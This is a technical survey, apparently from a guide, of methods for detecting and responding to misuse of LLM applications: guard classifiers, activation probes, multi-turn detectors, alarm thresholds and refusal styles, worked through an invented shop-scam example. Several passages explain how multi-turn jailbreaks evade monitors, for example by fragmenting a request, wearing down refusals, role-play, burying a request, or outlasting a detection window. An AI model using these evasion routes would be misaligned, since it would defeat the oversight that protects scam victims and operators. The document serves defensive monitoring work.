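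Newer models do better on some tests, especially their makers' own. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard, a classifier that judges records of an agent's actions under policies of up to 100 rules. Its largest version was 89.5% accurate on held-out cases from their own dataset and 76.8% on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B, whose developers built DynaBench, was 80.1% accurate on DynaBench and 64.1% on the AdaGuard data. A developer with a new policy can probably expect accuracy closer to the lower figure in each pair.

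A classifier may also flag a text without using the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting from the policy only the rule that each unsafe example violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The specialised DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. The shop can run the same check by deleting the rule that the scam emails violate and seeing whether the classifier still flags them.

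These models are slow compared with a small trained classifier. OpenAI screens content with faster classifiers first, and in some launches has used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. Speed is improving, though. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cut the average review time per task to 1.33 seconds, compared with 4.80 seconds for a fine-tuned LLM judge. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

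### Probes that read the model's activations

While an LLM processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In its simplest form, a linear probe, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability of harm. Because the LLM has already computed h, the probe has very little left to do. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

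*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Iris Cyber Probe, from the AI company Reflection AI, works on Beam, the company's own LLM. Unlike a linear probe on one token, this probe has its own memory, a running state of 128 numbers. At each token, it reads 5,120 activations from one layer, condenses them into 64 features, uses these to update the state, and computes a harm score from the state. The score can rise during a malicious request, fall if Beam refuses, and rise again if Beam later starts to help.

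The training set contained 52,387 conversations. About 28,000 came from deployment, 17,000 from automated red teaming and 7,000 from outside suppliers. An LLM divided the conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk by working through a series of policy questions. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks, 234,000 of them harmful.

The researchers set the thresholds so that each detector flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, and then compared the detectors on 6,282 new conversations. The text monitor in the table is Kimi K3, a general LLM that read each chunk together with the preceding conversation and a written policy:

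| | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris is clearly better at finding where the harm occurs, but the two detectors are nearly equal at detecting whether a conversation contains any harm. Only part of Iris's advantage on chunks comes from flagging more chunks overall, because it also led when the researchers compared the detectors across a range of low false-positive rates. Alfano and colleagues inspected the chunks counted as false alarms in harmful conversations and thought that many of them were harmful.

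Iris had also trained on data similar to the test data, while Kimi K3 had only the policy. On a separate set of single cybersecurity requests, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%, so the text monitor arguably did better on this set. The probe's performance depended heavily on the source of its training data. On real and supplier conversations, a version trained only on the synthetic conversations scored 0.70 and one trained on mixed data scored 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

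With 64 people using Beam at once, Iris reduced Beam's output per second by 0.6% when Iris had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when the two shared one. The 0.6% figure doesn't account for the extra processor, which lowered the output per processor by about 20% because Beam had been running on four. When Iris and Beam shared a processor, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few people would notice.

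A developer who rents a model through an API (a connection to a model on the provider's computers) usually can't build such a probe, because the provider sends back text, not activations. The shop could run the text through a second model of its own and attach a probe to that. Iris learned partly this way, from conversations that other models wrote and Beam then processed. But paying for the second model would remove most of the saving. Iris also applies one fixed policy on hacking, so a probe for gift-message scams would need its own labelled examples.

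### Which detector suits the gift message

| | Can it recognise the scam? | Delay | Running cost | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No, but they limit links, recipients and volume | Negligible | Negligible | Control of the code that runs the tool |
| Trained classifier | Yes, if the training data include similar scams | Small, and it can stop a reply midway | 23.7% extra in Anthropic's 2025 test, far less with a cascade | Many examples and the means to train |
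| Policy-reading model | Yes, from the written policy | Often a second or more | An extra model call for each check | A clear policy |
| Probe | Yes, if the training data include similar scams | About a tenth of a second for Iris on a shared processor | 0.6% to 4.8% less output for Iris | The model's activations and many examples |

Fixed rules and a policy-reading model are the obvious pair for a shop that rents its model. The policy reader's main drawback is delay, which hardly matters here because a gift email can wait a few seconds. *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable arrangement for AI agents. A trigger checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a monitoring model. At the shop, the trigger could allow an order lookup that satisfies the ownership rule, block a refund above the ceiling, and send every gift message to the policy reader.

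Most alarms would still be false because scams are rare. The largest AdaGuard model caught 82.2% of violations in the AdaGuard test data and flagged 3.2% of harmless cases. At those rates, 1,000 gift messages containing five scams would produce about four correct alarms and 32 false ones.

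## Experiments on detectors that follow the whole conversation

The shop's policy reader judges each gift message just before the email goes out. A patient customer can try to spread a scam over several turns so that no single message gives it away. In this invented session, a single-turn detector scores each turn from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.5:

| Turn | What the customer does | Score for the turn | Running sum |
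|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how long a parcel to an aunt will take | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks what people pay when customs holds a parcel | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 3 | Sends the aunt a greeting that says a present is on its way | 0.20 | 1.77 |
| 4 | Asks to send her a second note, saying that the present is delayed and giving a number to ring | 0.45 | 3.57 |

The detector raises no alert, although the customer is preparing to ask the aunt for money over the phone. This fits the definition of accumulated risk from Mishra and colleagues, in which the session violates the policy even though every turn stays below the threshold τ, and only a score G that uses the earlier turns can reach the session threshold θ.

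The last column shows a simple G. It is a cumulative sum, which Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use as one part of a larger detector:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + ln(r_t / (1 − r_t)) − b)

Here r_t is the score for the turn, and b is the average value of the logarithm in harmless conversations, −2 in this example. Each turn that looks more suspicious than usual adds to the sum. With θ at 3, the alarm goes off at turn 4. The sum can't fall below zero, so a customer can't offset later suspicious turns by chatting politely for twenty turns first. But an honest customer whose aunt really has a parcel stuck in customs could produce much the same scores.

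### Rereading the transcript

The most direct way to use earlier turns is to give a judge model the whole transcript and ask whether it shows misuse. The shop's policy reader already works this way when a gift message is due, because it is instructed to use the conversation.

A judge that rereads the conversation at every turn processes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 turns in an eight-turn session instead of eight. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) reduced this computation by training guard models on conversations compressed into a single structured prompt. The average conversation shrank from 3,231 tokens to 173, and the best model still caught 93.8% of the attacks in a public test set. This figure doesn't show how many harmless conversations the model would flag, but the reduction in tokens is large enough to weaken the objection that rereading takes too much computation.

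### Three running signals

Mishra and colleagues propose calculating three signals after each turn.

The first is drift from the opening intent. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If e₀ is the list for the user's opening request and e_t the list for a summary of the conversation so far, then

S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 2 when they are opposite.

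The second is accumulated disclosure. The program tracks what the assistant has revealed about each person or organisation k:

S₂ = Σ w_k · a_k² / Σ w_k^max.

Here a_k is the share of the tracked facts about k that the assistant has disclosed. Each disclosed fact adds between 0.05 (public) and 0.35 (restricted) to the weight w_k, and w_k^max is what the weight would be if all the tracked facts were disclosed. Squaring a_k makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts.

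The third is a decline in refusals. Each reply gets a 1 if the assistant refused or hedged and a 0 if it didn't. S₃ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the recent values, with the sign reversed, so it is positive when the assistant is refusing or hedging less often.

The default formula combines them into one score between 0 and 1:

CRA = 0.35 · S₁/2 + 0.45 · S₂ + 0.20 · σ(k · S₃),

where k sets how sharply σ reacts.

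Take a customer who is working on an invented scam against an aunt:

- The similarity between the opening and the current conversation is 0.4, so S₁ = 0.6, and half of that is 0.3.
- The assistant has disclosed three of six tracked facts about the aunt, with a weight of 0.45 out of a possible 0.75. S₂ is therefore 0.45 × 0.5² / 0.75 = 0.15.
- The assistant refused twice and then complied twice. The slope through 1, 1, 0, 0 is −0.4, so S₃ = 0.4. With k = 5, σ(2) = 0.88.

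The total is 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.88, or about 0.35. This is below the suggested warning threshold of 0.45, so it triggers no warning.

Half of that score comes from the drop in refusals. If the assistant had agreed to the first polite request, there would have been no such drop, and the score would have been lower even though the scam was more successful. Drift, by contrast, can be high in harmless conversations. A customer who asks about a late parcel and then orders a birthday present changes the subject about as much as a scammer does.

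The formula also gives 0.10 to a session in which nothing has happened, because σ(0) is 0.5. Oddly, the paper's harmless example sessions score lower, between 0.06 and 0.09, which the formula can produce only if refusals are rising.

### A small network that updates its score

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it revises at each step. CRA-Net, the trained detector of Mishra and colleagues, uses a common type called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of the old memory to keep:

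h_t = GRU(x_t, h_{t−1}), and p_t = σ(w · h_t + b).

The input x_t has eight numbers: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned names, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from any single-turn filter. The memory h_t has 128 numbers, and p_t is the estimated probability that the session is unsafe. Unlike the weighted sum, the network can learn that a little drift matters more when disclosures are rising too.

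During training, every turn gets the label of its whole session, and later turns count for more. A penalty discourages the network from storing the session's length in its memory, so that it can't use length as a shortcut.

### Results on CRA-Bench

The researchers tested these designs on 240 held-out sessions from CRA-Bench, their benchmark of eight-turn sessions with benign twins. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the misuse in a separate validation set. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, which read the whole transcript.

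| Detector | AUROC | Benign twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest drift in any turn | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Simple network without memory | 0.787 | 60.8% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 0% |

With 120 twins in the test, the weighted sum flagged 80 harmless sessions and CRA-Net flagged one.

The weighted sum's average AUROC obscures large differences between types of misuse. Its AUROC was 0.985 for users who asked for a forbidden procedure in fragments, 1.000 for users who wore down refusals, and 0.159 for users who collected facts about somebody. The last figure is far worse than guessing, mainly because the benign twins in that group contain famous names, which raise their scores. The failure is therefore partly due to the benchmark, but a shop would have the same problem if its honest customers mentioned many relatives.

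CRA-Net's result is fragile too. Its AUROC fell to 0.829 after the researchers paraphrased the templates. On the fragment attacks it fell to 0.417, and the share of twins flagged rose to 42.5%. Mishra and colleagues recommend a variant, CRA-Net DA, with a second penalty that stops the memory from recording the type of attack. The variant's AUROC was 0.919 both before and after paraphrasing, and it flagged 17.5% of the paraphrased twins. But a version with neither penalty ranked the paraphrased sessions better, with an AUROC of 0.931.

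### Attacks that were absent from training

A shop would want to know whether the network recognises an attack of a new kind. The researchers tested this by leaving one kind of attack out of training and then using it as the test. They first trained on two other kinds, and later added two more: users who first get the assistant to play an unrestricted character, and users who bury a harmful request in long harmless text. The table gives CRA-Net's AUROC on the paraphrased sessions:

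| Kind of attack left out | Trained on two other kinds | Trained on four other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of a procedure | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Wearing down refusals | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Collecting facts | 0.076 | 0.418 |
| Playing a character | – | 0.745 |
| Burying the request | – | 0.636 |

More varied training helped, but the network still ranked harmless sessions as more dangerous than two kinds of attack. Attacks that wear down the model's refusals are the exception, because a falling refusal rate looks much the same whatever the subject. The paper doesn't recommend the network for kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, such as a gift-message scam.

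Transfer to human-written attacks looks better at first. Mishra and colleagues applied the networks they had trained on synthetic sessions to 750 such attacks from the CoSafe dataset and 222 harmless chats, each three turns long. CRA-Net's AUROC was 0.919 and the variant's was 0.929.

CRA-Net still generally ranked attacks above harmless chats, but at the threshold carried over from the synthetic data it caught only 20.7% of the attacks while flagging 1.8% of the harmless chats. To catch 90% of the attacks, the researchers would have had to lower the threshold until it flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats, and they would have needed labelled human attacks to find that threshold. The attacks and the harmless chats also came from different collections, so the network may have separated them partly by differences between the collections.

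In another test, the recommended variant flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues present the second setting as ready for deployment because it also caught all the misuse in their synthetic test. I would be much less confident in a detector whose false positive rate drops from 100% to zero when the threshold moves by 0.016.

### Whether a judge is too expensive to use

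Mishra and colleagues treat GPT-4o-mini's perfect score as a ceiling that no practical detector can match. They consider the model impractical as a judge because of its cost, its delay of one to three seconds, and the need to send transcripts to another company. They put the cost at about $0.0003 a session, which comes to about $3 a month for the shop's 10,100 sessions. Running the judge after each of eight turns would cost at most about $24 a month.

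CRA-Net, the proposed alternative, is not much faster than a small guard model. The network takes 0.2 milliseconds per session, but calculating its three input signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session. Llama Guard 3, a small open guard model, processed the entire transcript in 84 milliseconds. Privacy is a better objection to guard models than speed, although a company that rents its model already sends every conversation to a provider.

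The perfect score mostly suggests that the benchmark is easy. Two small guard models with no training on CRA-Bench, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, also scored at least 0.979 on every kind of attack. On the human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 while Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. The comparison also includes only single-turn measures of drift and no ordinary single-turn moderator, so it doesn't show that each turn in these sessions would get past the filters developers already use.

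Judges make more mistakes on harder material. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, the security company Zscaler tested detectors on 14,038 conversations from many sources. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, caught 78.3% of the attacks and flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations. Zscaler's own small network caught 92.1% and flagged 2.8%, but the company had trained it on 98,626 conversations that covered many of the same strategies as the test set, an advantage Claude lacked. Part of the network's success came from relating the turns to one another. When Zscaler replaced the component that does this with a plain average over the turns, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6%.

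The evidence for the refusal signal is weak for a different reason. The program finds refusals by searching for keywords. Mishra and colleagues compared its output with Llama Guard 3's on 200 snippets and found no agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.00). But Llama Guard 3 was labelling content as safe or unsafe, not judging whether the assistant refused, so the comparison doesn't validate the keyword method or show that it fails.

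### DeepContext

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger recurrent detector built at Highflame, a company that sells AI security. The detector uses no hand-built signals. A fine-tuned BERT language model turns each user message into 1,024 numbers, and a three-layer GRU uses these to update a memory of 2,048 numbers. The final classifier receives both the memory and the numbers for the latest message, so one blatant request can set off the alarm without any build-up.

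The training set had 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. The public sources that the paper lists account for roughly 170,000, and the rest is proprietary. The test had 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Average turn of detection | Delay per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 5.83 | 4 ms |
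| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 81% | 5.73 | 317 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 36% | 84% | 3.12 | 64 ms |

The delay of 19 milliseconds is short enough for any chat, and the detector needs only a modest graphics processor. (The paper gives Granite Guardian's delay as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another.)

The accuracy figures should be read with more caution. DeepContext's precision implies about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. At that rate, in the shop's month of 100 misuse sessions and 10,000 harmless ones, the detector would raise about 350 false alarms and 83 correct ones, so only 19% of its alarms would be correct. The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns compared with four, so length could have helped a detector with a memory. A third of the attacks and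 a quarter of the harmless conversations came from collections that also supplied training data, although the individual conversations were new.

Albrethsen and colleagues tested four general or safety models as judges, giving them either the full conversation or only the last five turns. None did better with the full conversation, and Llama Guard 4's F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.42. A long harmless preamble probably dilutes the signs of misuse. However, an attacker can get around a five-turn window by waiting until earlier signs of misuse fall outside it.

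### A separate comparison

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, tested seven existing classifiers that other organisations had built. CRA-Net and DeepContext were not among them, so this is a check on the general approach and not on those two systems. One LLM played the attacker, using 13 multi-turn strategies, and another replied. A further test used attacks written by human red-teamers. In the results below, the replying model had instructions to comply, which leaves the blocking to the detector. Each threshold allowed 5% of harmless conversations to be stopped. The table gives the share of attacks in which at least one harmful reply got through:

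| Detector | Simulated attacks, GPT models | Simulated attacks, Gemini models | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3.8% | 13.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 9.6% | 21.2% | 56.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, current turn only | 28.4% | 47.6% | 68.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, with history | 59.1% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Conf-Guard | 3.4% | 12.5% | 47.2% |

Every detector in the table except Llama Guard 3 with history did much worse against people than against simulated attackers. Even Conf-Guard, the researchers' own method, let through nearly half of the human attacks. This is further reason to doubt that the near-perfect scores on CRA-Bench predict real performance.

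Adding the conversation history made Llama Guard 3 much worse on the simulated attacks and made little difference on the human ones. Earlier turns help only if the model can pick out what matters in them. The shop should therefore run its test scripts through the policy reader both with and without the earlier turns to see whether they help.

### Why the turn of detection matters

Suppose a customer sends a scam email in turn 4 of an eight-turn session. One detector raises the alarm at turn 4, before the email leaves, and another at turn 7. Both get full credit for recall because they caught the session, but only the first did so in time to protect the intended victim. Mishra and colleagues score each session by its highest value at any turn, which hides this difference.

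The detectors' reported times to detection also don't show whether the alarm comes in time, because they are counted back from the end of the session. CRA-Net raises the alarm an average of 1.83 turns before the end, at about turn 6 of 8, which is early enough only if the harm occurs after that.

Yan and colleagues use a more practical measure. If c is the turn in which the model first gives a harmful reply and d is the turn in which the detector raises the alarm, then

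lead = c − d.

A positive lead means the alarm came at least a turn before the harm. Five guard models that judge each turn separately had average leads between −0.07 and −0.89 turns, so they were late on average. SafeDream, which reads a language model's activations and simulates how the conversation might continue, had average leads of 1.06 to 1.20 turns on three test sets, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. The attacks and the matched harmless conversations came from different generators, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

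Earlier alarms come with more false alarms. When Yan and colleagues removed the cumulative sum from SafeDream, the lead on their main test set rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. The shop has little reason to accept more false alarms for a longer lead. Its application can hold an email while the detector runs, so a lead of zero is enough. An early warning is more useful in a chat that streams its reply to the user as the model writes it.

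The average turn of detection can also mislead if it covers only the attacks that a detector found. Qwen3Guard has the earliest average in the DeepContext comparison, turn 3.12, but it missed 64% of the attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues think it mainly caught the obvious ones. A more useful figure for the shop is the share of all scam sessions that the detector flags before the email goes out.

Zhang and colleagues show how to set a threshold for that figure. The developer collects n attack conversations, marks the last turn at which each could still be stopped in time, and chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least γ(n + 1) of them by that turn. The threshold will then stop a new attack from the same source in time with a probability of at least γ. With transcripts from 60 scam attempts and γ at 95%, the threshold has to stop at least 58 of them in time. With fewer than 19 transcripts,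 the only threshold that can guarantee 95% is one that stops every conversation at the start.

The guarantee does not cover false alarms, and it depends on future scammers resembling those in the collected data. When the researchers tested attack strategies left out of the calibration, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

### Harms that leave no time for a trend

Some harms are complete before any trend can appear. If the assistant agrees to a polite request for a fake delivery charge in the first turn, there is no drift, history of disclosures or fall in refusals to detect. The same was true of many requests to Grok, where a single message could publish an image. Only a check on the individual message, reply or tool call can catch these harms in time.

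*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a task split across requests often causes intermediate harms, such as obtaining credentials or scraping data, several requests before the one that completes the user's goal. A detector that waits for the whole plan to become clear will act too late to prevent them, so each of those actions needs its own check, regardless of the running score.

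Persistence may be a better warning sign than a gradual change of subject. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues, who found that multi-turn attacks work roughly like repeated single-turn attempts: the chance of success rises with the number of attempts, then levels off. Without training anything, the shop could count how many gift messages the policy reader has held in the session. Four held versions of the same delivery charge are much harder to explain innocently than a single held message, which may be a misunderstanding about a leaving present.

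## Evidence on responses after a detection

When the policy reader flags a gift message, the shop must decide how to respond. Blocking the message protects the recipient, but a false alarm would stop an honest customer's birthday greeting. The shop also has milder and harsher options, which suit different harms.

### The range of responses

| Response | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
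| Refuse, or answer only the safe part | Harmful text or information | The user can reword the request |
| Ask what the request is for | Requests with both honest and harmful uses | A liar can give a good reason |
| Hold a tool call until the user confirms it or logs in again | Mistakes and stolen accounts | A scammer will confirm the scam |
| Switch to a stricter or less capable model | Expert help that the weaker model can't give | Honest experts get worse answers |
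| Withdraw a tool for the rest of the session | Repeated attempts at one kind of action | Honest uses of the tool stop too |
| End the session | Persistent abuse | The user can open another |
| Send the case to a person | Serious harm and an ambiguous record | Delay and staff time |
| Restrict the account | Severe or repeated misuse | A false alarm locks out a customer |

Several of these responses would not stop the gift-message scam. A weaker model can write a message about a fake delivery charge as well as a strong model can. Asking the customer to confirm the email only catches mistyped addresses, and requiring a fresh login helps only if a thief is using someone else's account. Withdrawing the gift-message tool is more promising, because the customer can still look up orders and get refunds.

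Timing matters most when the shop can't undo the harm. The shop can't recall a sent email, but it can hold one for an hour before sending it. A wrongly paid refund is less urgent because the shop may be able to get the money back. Responses also vary in how easily the shop can reverse them. Releasing a held email takes one click, while a customer whose account the shop has closed may never return. Holding the action is therefore the natural choice when an alarm is uncertain and the harm would be irreversible.

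### Why most alarms are false

Take an invented application with 100,000 sessions a day, of which 50 are misuse. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 0.90 × 50 = 45 true alarms and 0.01 × 99,950 ≈ 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 4%. Now add a second check, which looks only at flagged sessions and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

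| | Misuse sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 50 | 99,950 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the detector | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| Kept by the second check | about 43 | about 20 | 68% |

The second check lowers recall from 90% to about 86%, but it also reduces the time staff spend reading alarms. If each alarm takes two minutes to read, the second check cuts the daily reading from about 35 hours with the detector alone to about two hours.

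The 2% figure is optimistic, because the 1,000 false alarms are the harmless sessions that look most like misuse, such as one about a collection for a leaving present. A second check will flag many of them for the same reasons. If it flagged 20% of them, 200 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 18%. The developer therefore has to measure the second check on sessions the detector has already flagged, not on ordinary traffic. A check that uses different information, such as the customer's order history, is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes.

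### When an alarm justifies a response

Let p be the probability that a session is misuse, C the cost of responding to an innocent customer, and H the harm that the response averts if the session really is misuse. On average, responding averts pH and costs (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C, which gives p > C / (C + H).

The threshold for responding depends only on the ratio of C to H. If the harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond whenever p is above about 1%.

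Suppose a successful scam costs the recipient $200, and holding an honest email until somebody has read it costs the shop perhaps $2 in staff time and annoyance. The shop should then hold any email with a probability of misuse above 2/202, or 1%. Closing an honest customer's account might cost $500 in lost business, so the probability would have to exceed 500/700, or 71%, even if the closure prevented the full $200 of harm. In the example above, the probability of misuse after an average alarm from the detector is 4%, which is high enough to justify a hold but not a closure. For an alarm that survives the second check, it is 68%, still slightly too low to justify a closure.

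The rule is easy to misapply in three ways:

- H includes only the harm that this response averts. If the shop has already held the scam email, closing the account can prevent only later scams, so H is probably smaller and the required probability higher.
- Precision is an average over all alarms. A session that barely crosses the alarm threshold is less likely to be misuse than one with a very high score.
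- A score of 0.8 is not a probability of 80%, especially if half of the detector's training examples were misuse. The developer has to check what share of real sessions with that score turned out to be misuse.

The dollar amounts are guesses, and for a threat or a leaked address they may reflect little more than how much the developer cares. But the rule does explain why different responses need different alarm thresholds. The shop can hold emails on weak evidence but require strong evidence before it closes an account.

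### How people react to refusals and partial answers

The cost of a false alarm depends partly on what the application tells the customer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this with 480 people in the United States, each of whom judged eight replies. The participants received a request and a motive to imagine. For example, they might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or want jokes that they could turn into insults. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply in advance:

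- a full answer;
- a bare refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a redirection to a safer topic;
- a partial answer, with general information but no usable detail.

Bare refusals got the worst ratings, particularly for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Partial answers lowered the positive ratings less than half as much. Refusals with a reason and redirections came in between, and giving a reason helped most with transparency. The imagined motive made almost no difference overall, and whether the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered much more.

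Participants liked full answers best even when they were playing somebody malicious, so these ratings don't measure safety. Participants were also acting a part and saw only one exchange at a time. Zheng and colleagues designed the partial answers to seem cooperative while being vague, with no statement that the model was refusing, so some participants may not have noticed the refusal. This gave the partial answers another advantage, but a developer should hesitate to copy it. If the shop's assistant answered a blocked gift message this way, an honest customer might think the message had been sent.

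OpenAI's safe completions are more open about what the model is leaving out. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, start from a weakness of training a model either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details in reply to a question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused the same question in slightly blunter words. With safe completions, the model learns to judge its own answer instead of the user's intent. During training, each reply earns the reward

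r = h · s,

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Helpfulness includes suggesting a safe alternative. With invented numbers, a complete but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) earns 0, a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) earns 0.1, and a refusal with useful safe advice (h = 0.6, s = 1) earns 0.6. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the technical details in the pyrotechnics example, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

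Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in this part of their training, and then compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers saw pairs of replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which:

| Model | Replies that reviewers considered safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
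| Experimental, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair is the fairer test, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that pair, helpfulness rose by a large amount and safety was roughly equal. On about 9,000 prompts scored by an automatic grader, safe completions improved safety mainly on ambiguous requests and did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but a model can raise its score just by adding good alternatives to a refusal. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with good alternatives two or three points.

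Unsafe replies also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. None of these results measure what people did with the replies.

Safe completion is part of the model's training, so a shop that rents a model has it only if the provider trained it in. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a related approach that keeps the refusal but steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. The shop can do something similar with ordinary code. A demand for money can't be made partly safe, but the assistant can offer to send the greeting without the demand.

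### What warnings did in two field studies

Two studies of other online services did measure behaviour after a warning. The reThink project ran on Pornhub in the United Kingdom. From February 2021, users there who searched for a term associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning. In March 2022, the site added a chatbot that told users such material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. The chatbot used scripted replies and buttons, not an LLM. Searches for any of more than 28,000 banned terms triggered it, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that operated the chatbot.

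Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, followed the project until August 2023. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 contacts with the helpline. That is roughly one website visit for every 5,700 appearances. The operators also switched the chatbot off for most of July 2023, which allows a comparison:

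| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The share of flagged searches fell by about a fifth after the chatbot was introduced and rose by 9% when it was removed, which is consistent with the chatbot deterring some people. Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the warning and chatbot together reduced these searches. The evidence for the chatbot's effect on its own is weaker than it appears in the table. The site had reworded the warning in May and June 2023, so July 2023 differed from the year before in the warning's wording as well as the chatbot. When the site restored the chatbot in August, the share was not significantly different from that in the original warning-only period, although there were few data for August.

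The evaluation also had no control group and no data from before the first warning, so nobody can calculate the warning's own effect. It counted browser sessions, and one person may have had many. People who stopped searching on Pornhub may have searched elsewhere. The number of times the chatbot appeared is also uncertain, because one set of the partners' records has 2.77 million sessions and another has 2.19 million for about the same period.

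Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, which Scanlan and colleagues interpret as a sign that people desisted. Some surely did, but a person who used a banned term by accident, or who tried once and found nothing, would also trigger only one warning.

The evaluation is more useful for showing how false alarms affect users. Several people rang the helpline in a panic, afraid that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others wanted technical help to get rid of the warning. Most chatbot users pressed buttons instead of typing. In the sample of conversations that Scanlan and colleagues could read, the chatbot handled about half of the typed ones badly. One user wrote that the search had been an accident and asked how to get out.

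*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) tested warnings on Pigg Party, a Japanese app in which mostly young people chat through avatars. Unlike reThink, the study had a control group. A model estimated each player's risk of breaking the rules on sexual grooming, such as by asking for photos or a meeting, and their risk of being the target of such behavior. The study randomly split users into two halves. Each day, up to 200 high-risk players in one half got a message saying that their way of playing resembled that of people who had run into trouble, and repeating three safety rules. High-risk players in the other half got no message.

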